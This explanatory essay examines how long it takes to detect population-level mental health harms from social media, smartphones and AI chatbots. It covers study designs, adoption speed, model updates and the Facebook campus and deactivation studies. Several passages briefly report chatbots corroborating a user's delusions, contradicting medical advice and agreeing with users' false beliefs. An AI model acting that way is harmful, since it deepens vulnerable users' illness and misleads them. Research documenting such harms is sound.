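# Deployment speed and the time it takes to detect population-level harms

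## What a detection lag is and what counts as credible evidence

Facebook opened to students at Harvard in February 2004. *Social Media and Mental Health*, by the economists Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (*American Economic Review*, November 2022), estimated how the site's arrival on American campuses had changed students' mental health. The economists compared colleges that got Facebook at different times, an approach known in economics as quasi-experimental. When they circulated a draft in August 2021, seventeen and a half years after the site opened, they described their estimates as the first quasi-experimental ones for social media and mental health.

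A detection lag is the time between a technology reaching many people and the first credible estimate of its effect on them. Here, an estimate counts as credible if the study design separates the technology's effect from other differences between users and non-users. Social media, smartphones and AI chatbots all reached mass use before anyone had credible estimates of their effects on mental health. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raise the same problem with each release.

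The length of a detection lag depends on which start and end dates are used. Facebook launched in February 2004, but it reached few people when it had only a thousand users at Harvard. It had 3.85 million users by September 2005 and opened to the general public a year later. Randomised trials that paid people to cut down on social media were in print by 2020, before the campus estimate. The lag is about fourteen years if counted from 2006 to 2020, and nearly nineteen if counted from Facebook's launch to the campus estimate's publication in a journal.

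### Where the time goes

A lag has four parts, and they can be very unequal.

The interval from exposure to effect is the time a harm takes to develop. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm sent to a support group. Among the 64 reports that gave a duration of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a trial of giving up AI, stopping reduced loneliness more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while their daily hours of use made no detectable difference. This also hints that harm accumulates slowly, but the trial did not randomise account age, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways.

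The next part of the lag is the time between an effect occurring and its appearing in recorded data. For Facebook, this interval happened to be short because the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly survey, had asked students the same mental health questions since spring 2000. The survey never asked about social media, so the economists knew only whether a student's college had the site. Rare psychiatric outcomes are usually recorded in medical files, and whether those files mention chatbots depends largely on whether a clinician thinks to ask. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports a prevalence of 0.013% in one American provider's records, acknowledges that the way cases are identified biases the count, and recommends that psychiatrists routinely ask about AI use.

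For Facebook, the longest part of the detection lag was between collecting the data and producing a credible estimate. The last survey wave in the dataset dates from spring 2008, and the draft dates from August 2021. That thirteen-year gap was unrelated to how slowly the harm developed.

The last interval runs from the estimate to public knowledge of it. The draft was available fifteen months before the journal version, and the American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022), a short summary for general readers, followed in December. A company that studies its own users could withhold its findings indefinitely, which is a reason to end the detection lag only when outsiders can read the result.

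The delay before anyone acts is separate from the detection lag. A government may know of a harm for years and do nothing, and a company may change its product on a hunch. But the two delays interact. According to the University of Cambridge's account of *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that technology companies use the lack of hard evidence to resist regulation. For that reason, the two researchers would lower the threshold of evidence for testing remedies.

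### A shifted average, a rare outcome and a single case

Population-level harm can be a small average change in many people. Researchers express such changes in standard deviations (SD), the usual spread of scores on a scale, so that they can compare studies that used different questionnaires. If scores on a distress questionnaire have an SD of 20 points, a rise of 3 points is 0.15 SD. The Facebook estimate was 0.085 SD, which Braghieri and colleagues translate into a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%.

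Few individuals would notice a shift of 0.1 SD in themselves, but it matters across a population. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve and that the 5% of people with the highest scores need treatment. If everyone's score rises by 0.1 SD, the share above the same line becomes 6.1%. Among 10 million young people, about 110,000 more would need treatment.

Population-level harm can also be a rise in the rate of a rare, severe outcome, such as psychosis or suicide, that hardly changes the average. If an outcome affects one person in 10,000 each year and a technology doubles that rate, a year-long trial with 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users would most likely record no cases. With 100,000 people in each group, one would expect 20 cases among users and 10 among non-users, but chance alone would split 30 cases at least that unevenly about one time in ten. Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's users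 at 900 million a week, and among that many people the same doubling would mean 90,000 extra cases a year.

Counting such cases is hard even for the company that holds the conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07%, and warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. This is because false positives can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. For example, if a condition affects one person in 10,000 and a detector is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, then in a million people it correctly flags 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flags 9,999 who are not. Even if the 0.07% figure were exact, it would not measure ChatGPT's effect, because people also develop psychosis without chatbots and OpenAI gives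 no rate for similar people who do not use one.

A London coroner's inquest attributed the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2017, to depression and the negative effects of online content. A finding about a single case can be correct without showing whether such deaths have become more common. Orben and Matias begin their paper with this difficulty.

The cause of an individual case is often unclear too. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice during a drug-induced manic episode. Nobody can rerun the episode without the chatbot, or without the drugs, to see what would have changed. Collecting more cases helps clinicians learn what to look for, but it does not show how common the harm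 is. The 185 reports came from people who had sought out a place to report harm, and Morrin and colleagues offer them only as a preliminary signal.

### Separating an effect from everything else

To know what a technology did to someone, one would have to observe the same person with and without it. This obstacle is usually called the fundamental problem of causal inference (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*). The standard substitute is a comparison group of people who resemble the users but do not have the technology, and whose outcomes therefore show what would have happened to the users without it.

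People who choose to use a product lightly or not at all make a poor comparison group because a third factor may drive both their use and the outcome, a problem called confounding. Braghieri and colleagues give the example of a break-up, which worsens mental health and leaves more free time for social media. The same problem applies to chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a site for talking with chatbot characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained engagement was associated with lower well-being, even after adjustment for well-being at the start, but a break-up or a lost job during the year could produce the same pattern.

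Causation could also run the other way, with lonely people seeking out chatbots. Zhang and colleagues measured later engagement and later well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had better data, with more than 2,000 adults over 12 months, and found signs of both directions. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, and greater use in turn predicted greater isolation. But chatbot use predicted isolation only when Folk and Dunn measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader measure of social connection, they found only that feeling disconnected predicted chatbot use.

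When two reasonable measures give different answers, a researcher who chooses between them after seeing the data can report whichever is more striking. Pre-registration prevents this by having researchers publish the outcomes they will measure and their planned analysis before the data arrive, so readers can check the paper against the plan. Folk and Dunn describe their own analyses as exploratory and urge caution for that reason. Braghieri and colleagues, who worked with old survey data, addressed the same problem by combining all the survey's questions about recent mental health into one index. Neither approach removes confounding, because heavy and light users are different kinds of people even in a pre-registered comparison.

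A randomised trial deals with both confounding and reverse causation because chance decides who uses the technology. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned some people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, over three weeks, and others to a control group. Lonely people should end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, so a later difference in loneliness comes from either the chatbot or chance. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce.

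A randomised trial can only measure differences between the groups it compares. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomised 981 people, all of whom used a chatbot. The trial can compare kinds of chatbot or conversation, but it can't measure the effect of using a chatbot at all. If everybody's loneliness changed over the month, the holidays or the season might be the reason.

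Once almost everyone uses a product, researchers tend to run deactivation experiments, which ask randomly chosen users to stop using it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that stopping does not necessarily undo the effects of years of use. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo gave it up for a week, they would keep nearly all their fluency, but that would not mean the app had taught them nothing. A deactivation experiment can therefore credibly estimate the effect of stopping for a few weeks and still be a poor guide to the effect of having had the product since childhood.

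### A difference-in-differences calculation

In a natural experiment, something outside users' control gives a technology to some people before others, creating a comparison group without random assignment. Facebook, for example, required a college email address and opened campus by campus, so a student's access depended on their college rather than their mood. However, the order was not random, since more selective colleges came first.

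Difference-in-differences is a standard method for comparing groups that start from different levels. Here are four invented averages on a distress scale from 0 to 100, where higher is worse.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College that gets the site | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| College still without it | 30 | 33 | +3 |

After one college got the site, the two colleges differed by 13 points, 10 of which were there before. Distress rose 6 points at the college that got the site, but that includes whatever made students everywhere more distressed that year. Subtracting the other college's rise gives an effect of (46 − 40) − (33 − 30) = 3 points, or 0.15 SD if the standard deviation is 20 points.

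That figure is right only if the college with the site would also have risen by 3 points, to 43, without it. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and nobody can directly observe whether it holds. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, stresses that the assumption is about additive changes. Suppose distress instead grows in proportion to its starting level. The college without the site rose by 10%, so the other would have reached 44 anyway, and the estimated effect shrinks to 2 points. If both colleges had started at 30, the two calculations would have agreed, which is why Eckles finds the method most credible when the groups start out similar.

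Natural experiments of this sort have an advantage over trials of scattered individuals because they capture spillovers, the effects of one person's use on people who use the product less or not at all. For example, a college's average includes students who never joined Facebook but whose friends all did.

### When there is no harm to find

If a technology does no harm, there is no detection lag, however many years pass before anyone knows it is harmless. People living through those years have no way to tell whether harm is going undetected, because they would probably see much the same things either way: distressing individual stories, surveys in which heavy users do worse, and researchers who disagree about both.

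A long wait for proof of harm is therefore not evidence that the harm exists or that it doesn't. A decade without proof is weak reassurance if nobody was collecting the data. In the University of Cambridge account, Matias objects to telling people to mistrust their own experience for lack of evidence that no one is compiling.

The wait for evidence ends at the first credible estimate of the effect, whatever its sign or size. An estimate near zero can end the wait if it is precise. A result of 0.02 SD with a margin of error of 0.03 makes an average effect above 0.05 SD unlikely. With a margin of 0.15, the same result is compatible with an effect of 0.17 SD, twice the size of the Facebook estimate, so the question stays open. Researchers can tell whether the wait was a detection lag or a period of unfounded concern only after they have a credible estimate.

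A study can also appear to find no effect because of its method. Replying to readers of the same post, Eckles quoted the economist Scott Cunningham on the Facebook data. In the period-by-period comparison, the formula economists had long used shows no clear effect, while newer formulas, which allow effects to vary between groups and over time, show one. Cunningham concluded that a researcher who had done the study five years earlier would have found nothing. Even a precise estimate of zero average effect would provide very little evidence about rare severe outcomes, because a trial large enough to measure the average well may contain no severe cases.

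## How fast social media, smartphones and chatbots reached mass use

A third of American adults had used a chatbot less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Social media took about five years from Facebook's launch to reach a similar share, and smartphones took up to four years from the first iPhone. Fast adoption makes harm harder to measure because it shortens the period in which researchers can find a large comparison group of non-users.

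### Time to reach a third and half of American adults

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming measure adoption from the launch of each technology's first mass-market product. For generative AI (software that produces text, images or other media on request), they choose ChatGPT. The nearest equivalents for social media and smartphones are Facebook, launched in February 2004, and the iPhone, on sale from June 2007. Both choices are debatable, since MySpace and the BlackBerry came earlier.

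The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults about social media, smartphones and chatbots. The figures below come from three of its publications: an archived social media fact sheet, *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) and *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

| | Counted from | About a third of adults | About half of adults | Source and definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
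| Social media | Facebook, February 2004 | 5.2 years (36%, April 2009) | 7.3 years (50%, May 2011) | Pew Research Center: uses at least one platform |
| Smartphones | iPhone, June 2007 | 3.9 years (35%, May 2011) | 5.5 years (51%, January 2013) | Pew Research Center: owns a smartphone |
| Chatbots | ChatGPT, November 2022 | About 1.7 years (33%, summer 2024) | 3.2 years (49%, February 2026) | Pew Research Center: ever uses a chatbot (in 2024, has ever used one) |

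A survey shows only that a technology had reached a given share by the survey date, so the true times may be shorter. This matters most for smartphones, because Pew first asked about them in May 2011, when 35% of adults already owned one.

The chatbot figures also use the loosest definition of a user. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once could count as a user in 2024, whereas someone who owns a smartphone probably uses it every day. Only 24% of adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, so by that stricter definition chatbots had not reached a third of adults after more than three years.

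Young people adopted social media earlier than averages for all adults suggest. Between December 2005 and August 2006, the share of 18- to 29-year-olds using it rose from 16% to 41%, while use among people aged 30 to 49 stayed below 10%. By May 2008, 60% of the younger group used social media, three years before half of all adults did. Any harm concentrated among the young would have started correspondingly early. None of these surveys covers children.

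Older people have taken up AI faster than they took up social media. Perrin's *Social Media Usage* (2015) found that 35% of Americans aged 65 or over used social media, eleven years after Facebook's launch. *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, found that 34% of registered voters in that age group had used an AI service in the past week, three years after ChatGPT's launch.

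### Comparisons with older technologies

Bick and colleagues surveyed more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024. They copied the wording of a government survey that began asking about computers in 1984, to compare answers across decades. About 39% of respondents used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. Personal computers had reached 20% three years after IBM released its first model in 1981, and the internet two years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

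Generative AI's lead over computers came from use outside work, which was 34% for generative AI and had been 5% for computers. Use at work was nearly equal, at 27% for generative AI and 25% for computers.

The economists later raised their estimate for late 2024 to 45% in the journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (*Management Science*, 2026). Their continuing series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, put the share at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The share had passed half in the second quarter of 2025, about nine months before Pew found 49%. The series leaves out people over 64, who use AI less, and includes tools other than chatbots, such as image generators.

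Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares the spread of ChatGPT with how American households took up electricity, telephones, microwaves and other technologies. The time needed to reach 70% of households fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000. Extending the trends to 2022 gives about 8 years to reach 10% of households and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of the US population used ChatGPT weekly within just under two years of its release, and 30% did about six months later.

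Epoch AI estimated the number of American users by multiplying OpenAI's worldwide user numbers by the American share of visits to the ChatGPT website. For daily use, the same method gives 160 million users × 15.7% ≈ 25 million Americans, or 7.4% of a population of 340 million. These estimates would be inaccurate if Americans visited the website more or less often than other users do.

Surveys suggest that the estimated time to reach 10% may be too long. Bick and colleagues cite a YouGov survey from April 2024, 17 months after launch, which found that 18% of American adults used ChatGPT at least weekly. The historical trend is a weaker part of the comparison because Epoch AI fitted it only to technologies that eventually reached 70% of households, and most of these were appliances that people had to buy.

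### Users worldwide

Global numbers come mostly from companies and from firms that estimate traffic. *How ChatGPT Managed to Grow Faster Than TikTok or Instagram* (Chow, 2023) attributes the most famous one, that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users in two months, to the analytics firm Similarweb. OpenAI's own count of weekly users took much longer to reach 100 million. In August 2024 the company reported 200 million weekly users (quoted in Willison, 2024), which it said was twice the number of the previous November. *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* (The News in Data) compares chatbots and social media from their launch dates.

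| Milestone | Product | Time from launch | Source and definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | ChatGPT | 2 months | Chow: monthly users, Similarweb estimate |
| 100 million | ChatGPT | About 12 months | Willison: weekly users, OpenAI's count |
| 100 million | TikTok | 9 months | Chow: users |
| 100 million | Instagram | 2.5 years | Chow: users |
| 1 billion | ChatGPT | Under 4 years | The News in Data: weekly users |
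| 1 billion | Facebook | 8.5 years | The News in Data: users (Facebook counted monthly) |

Smartphones have no equivalent entry. Many manufacturers sell them, and sales figures include replacements for old phones.

A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so the comparison at a billion probably understates ChatGPT's lead over Facebook. Duplicate accounts have the opposite effect. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports OpenAI's admission that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

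OpenAI reported more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users by early December 2026, up from 900 million in February, with over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. The detailed usage data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) exclude under-18s, so outsiders cannot use them to measure how quickly teenagers adopted ChatGPT.

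### How definitions change the ranking

Chatbots reached mass use fastest on most measures, but the ranking depends partly on the start date chosen for each technology. Counting from September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, social media reached half of American adults in 4.7 years and moves ahead of smartphones, which took 5.5 years. Counting from the 2020 release of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, chatbots took about 5.7 years, which puts them slightly behind smartphones.

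Measuring chatbot adoption from GPT-3 is hard to defend unless smartphone adoption is also measured from an earlier product, such as the IBM Simon of 1994. Dates for older technologies are no more certain. Bick and colleagues chose their start dates partly by asking ChatGPT. They treat the IBM PC of 1981 as the first mass-market computer, but note that three popular home computers went on sale in 1977.

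The date a product reached mass use also depends on which population is counted. According to Perrin's figures, half of American internet users were on social networking sites in 2009, but half of all adults were not until 2011. Internet users are the better denominator for judging how attractive a product was to people who could get it, while all adults are better for studying harm across a population, because people without access are unexposed too.

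Estimates of current AI use vary widely even within the same country and year. Edison Research found that the share of American adults who had used an AI platform in the past week was 52% in February 2026 and 65% in May (PPC Land, 2026). In a Pew survey that February, a smaller share, 49%, said they ever used a chatbot. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) found that 64% were using AI tools at least monthly around the turn of the year.

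Question wording probably explains some of this. In Epoch AI's late 2025 article, about 39% of registered voters reported using AI tools at least once or twice a week, but 60% of men and 54% of women had used at least one such tool in the past week. People may not think of a search engine or a messaging app as AI until somebody names it.

The number of people whose chatbot use is most relevant to mental health may be much smaller than any of these totals. In a Pew survey, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, and 4% for companionship. With around 270 million adults in the country, that is still about 27 million and 11 million people.

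ChatGPT is probably not the fastest-growing app in history, despite its reputation. *How popular is ChatGPT?*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI's likely effects, traces the claim to a bank analyst who could not remember an app growing so quickly. News reports turned this cautious remark into a claim that ChatGPT had set a record. AI Impacts found that Pokémon GO, a phone game released in 2016, grew substantially faster, including as a share of all internet users.

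That comparison is rough, since AI Impacts spent only a day or two on it and had to fill gaps in the data by assuming exponential growth. Epoch AI considers the Pokémon GO example debatable because the 100 million figure counts downloads rather than monthly users. The game also had months of publicity before its release, while ChatGPT had almost none.

How long people keep using a product matters more for detecting harm than which product reached 100 million users first. If people play a game for only a few weeks, a harm that develops slowly has little time to appear. OpenAI found that people who signed up for ChatGPT from October 2025 sent 50% more messages a day after six months than at the start. Adoption curves don't show this growth in exposure because they count each person once, however much that person uses the product.

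### Phones and networks were already in place

Chatbots could spread quickly because most people already owned everything they needed to use one. Personal computers were expensive, and the early internet required a modem and a subscription. In 2024, 91% of American adults owned a smartphone, and a third had tried a chatbot. Bick and colleagues suggest that low cost and ease of use explain much of generative AI's faster adoption than personal computers outside work. ChatGPT had a free version and a plain text box, so trying it took a few minutes.

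Social media had some of the same advantages, since Facebook was free and its first users had college internet connections. But in 2005 few people could use it away from a computer. Smartphones later removed that limit, and nearly everyone had one by the time chatbots arrived.

Companies can now reach people without even a sign-up by adding AI to products they already use. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Epoch AI thinks this probably explains the billion monthly users Meta claims for it, although some may have opened it by accident. Google displays AI summaries above its search results, and 60% of American adults told Pew they read them. That is more than the share who use chatbots, and it includes people who never decided to adopt AI.

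### How fast an update spreads

Adoption speed is how quickly people start using a product, and update speed is how quickly a change to the product reaches its existing users. For chatbots, update speed can be far higher than adoption speed. A chatbot's model runs on the company's servers, so users have nothing to install when the company replaces it. The change can reach the whole user base within days, as with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

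According to OpenAI's figures, ChatGPT gained roughly 43 million weekly users a month between late February and the end of September 2026. Changing the model for all 1.2 billion users would expose nearly thirty times as many people to something new as a month of that growth. Someone who has used ChatGPT the same way since 2022 has still been through several such changes.

Updates spread more slowly when users have to act. About half of eligible iPhones moved from Apple's iOS 17 operating system to iOS 18 within five weeks, but reaching 70% took around five months. Software developers who pay to build on AI models usually choose which model to use. On OpenRouter, which gives them access to many models, almost all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months, according to Epoch AI.

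A new frontier model may reach only some chatbot users at first. In April 2025, only about 5% of ChatGPT users paid, and the rest mainly used weaker free models. A modest change to the free model could therefore affect population-level harm more than releasing a much more capable model to subscribers.

Social media companies can change their products just as quickly. Facebook introduced its News Feed to all its users in September 2006 and has since been able to change how the feed ranks posts without users installing anything. But a ranking change mostly affects which posts people see and in what order, and other people still write most of those posts. A new chatbot model can change the wording, tone and advice of every reply, including how readily the chatbot agrees with a user's false beliefs. Those replies appear in private conversations, so friends and relatives are less likely to notice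 the change.

If an update to an established chatbot causes harm, the detection lag for that harm starts with the update, even if most users adopted the chatbot years earlier. Such an update reaches many people at once, so researchers have almost no time before exposure is widespread, whereas they have some time with a new technology because its user base grows over months or years.

Updates can also make a credible estimate out of date. A four-week trial might finish before the model changes, but a study of harm that takes a year to develop would probably span several versions. Social media has the same problem over a longer period. The survey data behind the Facebook campus estimate predate the site's Like button.

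## Social media: what was found, and when

Researchers published their studies of social media in a different order from the one in which they collected the data. The Facebook college study uses the oldest data, from 2000 to 2008, but it was published after several trials in which people gave up Facebook, the earliest of which ran in 2015. Two much larger trials ran in 2020 and were published in 2025. Most of the experimental evidence is about adults, although the most heated debate is about teenagers.

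### The first deactivation experiments

In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues count seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The first published was Morten Tromholt's *The Facebook Experiment* (2016). In late 2015, Tromholt randomly assigned 1,095 people in Denmark to stop using Facebook for a week or keep using it as usual. Those who stopped reported higher well-being.

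Tromholt's 2016 trial was randomised, so it meets the test for a credible estimate. Facebook's detection lag was therefore arguably ten years, counted from when the site opened to the general public. One could reasonably set the trial aside because it lasted only a week and participants knew which group they were in. The lag would then be fourteen years, ending with the larger trials published in 2020.

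*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, by Allcott and three other economists, is the best known of the 2020 publications. They paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018. The roughly 1,700 participants all used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and were willing to leave it for a month for $102. Those who left were 0.09 standard deviations less likely to say they had felt depressed in the past month.

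Braghieri and colleagues (Braghieri also worked on the 2018 trial) list several weaknesses of experiments that pay people to use social media less. Participants may guess what the researchers expect and answer to match, and the money may cheer them up. The three experiments closest to the college study lasted between 1 and 12 weeks and mostly measured general well-being, with a single question about a recognised psychiatric condition. The experiments also fail to capture spillovers between users. For example, someone who leaves Facebook while their friends stay may miss invitations, which would not happen if all their friends left too.

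### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

The college study avoids most of these problems because Facebook reached whole communities at once. By September 2005 about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, and in early 2006 the average user logged in six times a day.

Braghieri and colleagues determined when Facebook arrived at 775 colleges. They used existing lists for the first 100 and archived copies of the site's front page, which used to display the newest colleges, for the rest. The American College Health Association then added these dates to its own survey and removed anything that could identify a college. The economists received more than 430,000 responses from 17 survey waves, along with the semester in which Facebook arrived at each college.

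Their main model extends the subtraction in the two-college example to many colleges and many dates:

poor mental health = college level + survey-wave level + β × (Facebook available) + student characteristics + error

The college level accounts for lasting differences between colleges, and the wave level accounts for anything that affected students everywhere that semester. β is the remaining change associated with Facebook's arrival. The simplest version, which groups colleges by arrival semester, gives 0.137 SD, and adjusting for student and college characteristics lowers it to 0.124. Comparing each college with itself over time gives 0.085, the figure the economists prefer, and letting each group of colleges follow its own straight-line trend gives 0.077.

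The preferred estimate has a standard error of 0.033, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 0.15 SD. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a very small effect to one nearly twice the estimate.

Depression and anxiety worsened most, and the estimates for anorexia and bulimia were close to zero. The effect was larger among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics predicted a higher risk of mental illness. In the fifth of students at highest predicted risk, use of depression services such as therapy and antidepressants rose by 0.063 SD. The share of students who said depression, anxiety or seasonal affective disorder had hurt their academic work rose by 3 percentage points, from 13%.

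Students who had access to the site for longer had worse mental health. The economists could measure this because final-year students had usually had access for more semesters than first-years at the same college. Five semesters of access raised the probability of a depression diagnosis by around 32% and of being in therapy for depression by around 50%, both relative increases from low starting rates.

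Students might have become more willing to admit to symptoms rather than more ill. Braghieri and colleagues checked for this in several ways and found that, after Facebook arrived, students did not leave fewer mental health questions blank or report more of other stigmatised experiences, such as illegal drug use or sexual assault.

The economists think the most likely mechanism is unfavourable social comparison, in which people compare their own lives with the flattering versions their friends post. Effects were larger among students with more reason to feel left out, especially those who lived off campus or had credit card debt. Facebook's arrival also led students to think that their fellow students drank more, although reported drinking barely changed and their guesses became no more accurate. Beliefs about illegal drug use did not change, which fits the fact that students at the time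 often posted photographs of drinking on Facebook but rarely of drug use.

This evidence is indirect, because students who live off campus differ from other students in many ways besides how they compare themselves with their peers. There was little support for the main rival explanation, that the site distracted students. The share who reported trouble with the internet or computer games rose by about 5%, an increase that chance could explain.

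Braghieri and colleagues also estimate that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among American students between 2000 and 2019. The site's arrival raised the share reporting severe depression by 2.96 percentage points, and the total rise was about 12 points. The 24% is best read as a rough illustration, because the calculation assumes that Facebook's effect stayed the same for fifteen years and did not accumulate. The economists note that their own results on length of exposure cast doubt on the second assumption.

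### The missing feed and the unlike colleges

In 2004 and 2005 Facebook was a set of profile pages, with no feed of posts, no general photo sharing and no phone app. In *thefacebook and mental health trends*, Eckles uses the site's original name, thefacebook, to stress how little it resembled current social media.

By the end of 2005 nearly all American colleges had Facebook, so the comparison between colleges with and without it ended about nine months before the News Feed appeared. The 0.085 SD estimate therefore applies to profile pages on a computer. The missing feed is no reason to doubt the estimate for the product those students used, but applying it to Instagram or TikTok requires a further argument.

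Braghieri and colleagues suggest that the effect could be stronger now, because Facebook still encourages people to compare themselves with friends and an algorithm delivers material for comparison to their phones all day. But they concede that a wider network could weaken the effect, because people may compare themselves less with strangers than with classmates. They also point out that their estimate for severe depression, 0.07 SD, is close to the 0.09 SD for feeling depressed in the 2018 trial, by which time Facebook had a feed. The two studies used different populations and questions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

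Eckles mainly questions whether the estimate is right even for 2004. Because of the survey association's privacy rules, the data sort colleges into only four groups, by the semester in which Facebook arrived. The first group includes Harvard and other elite universities, and the last includes many community colleges. Before Facebook arrived, students in the first group had worse mental health, by about as much as the whole estimated effect.

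The result is statistically significant only when both the first and last groups of colleges are included. Without the first group, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 SD with a standard error of 0.040, so its confidence interval includes zero. The two estimates are well within each other's margins of error, so this doesn't show that the effect disappears, but it does show that much of the study's precision comes from comparing colleges that had little in common.

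The economists replied that leaving out the first group would lower the estimate even if Facebook's effect were real, because students there were at higher risk and had used the site longest. Eckles accepts this point about the size of the average effect. But he argues that if those students were already at higher risk, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have changed in the same way as other students' without Facebook.

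Comparing students at the same college in the same survey wave avoids that problem, and it also points to harm from longer exposure. Eckles does not assess this analysis, noting that it avoids some threats to validity but has others. The study's design is credible, but its result is moderately fragile. A reader could reasonably take it as evidence of harm while doubting the exact size of the effect.

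### Two trials in 2020, published in 2025

Allcott and colleagues ran the largest deactivation experiments so far, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta placed invitations at the top of users' feeds in late summer 2020. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all aged 18 or over and using the platform at least 15 minutes a day.

The researchers paid a randomly assigned 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, until the day after the presidential election. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the trial measures the effect of five additional weeks away. Because both groups were asked to take a break, both knew they were in a deactivation study, which made it less likely that expectations alone would produce a difference between them.

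Afterwards, participants said how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the previous four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one index.

| Platform | Participants | Improvement in the index | p-value | p-value adjusted for other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 19,857 | 0.060 SD | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |
| Instagram | 15,585 | 0.041 SD | 0.016 | 0.14 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero. The adjustment matters because the researchers had listed 61 main outcomes in advance, most of them political. If deactivation had no effect, about three of 61 independent tests would come out below 0.05 by chance. After adjustment, the Instagram result misses the threshold the team had registered. It is weak evidence of a small benefit, but it does not prove that there was no effect.

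Both effects are small. Allcott and colleagues compare them with psychological interventions in a published review, where the average intervention improved emotional state by 0.27 SD, more than four times the Facebook effect. A separate index of young Americans' emotional state worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022.

Some features of the trial may have made the measured effects smaller than the harm the platforms do. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way, so the trial compares each platform with whatever replaced it. The final survey ran from 4 to 18 November, after participants could use their accounts again. Someone who answered on the last day had been back on the platform for two of the four weeks they were describing. The election could have made the measured effects larger if political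 news made Facebook unusually stressful that autumn, although the researchers found no larger effect among people more engaged in politics.

The Facebook benefit seemed to come from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women aged 18 to 24. The researchers had not preregistered these comparisons, so the findings would need to be tested in another trial. All participants were 18 or older.

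Meta could not block publication, and the outside academics had the final say over the analysis. Even so, the emotional results came out four years and five months after the final survey. The researchers had planned a single paper but couldn't fit both the political and emotional results into it, and they published the political results first, in 2024.

### Project Mercury

Meta was also studying deactivation on its own. According to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*, the company began a study code-named Project Mercury in 2019 to examine how its apps affected well-being, polarisation and daily social life. Outsiders know about it mainly from court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. News organisations reported on the filings in November 2025.

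The filings describe a 2020 experiment with the survey firm Nielsen. According to internal documents quoted in the filings, a week without Facebook left people with “lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison” (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). According to The Express Tribune (2025), the experiment also covered Instagram. The school districts allege that Meta then called off further work, told staff that the “existing media narrative” about the company had tainted the findings, and never disclosed them.

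Some employees disagreed. One wrote that the Nielsen study “does show causal impact on social comparison”, according to Firstpost. Another compared keeping quiet to tobacco companies hiding their research on cigarettes.

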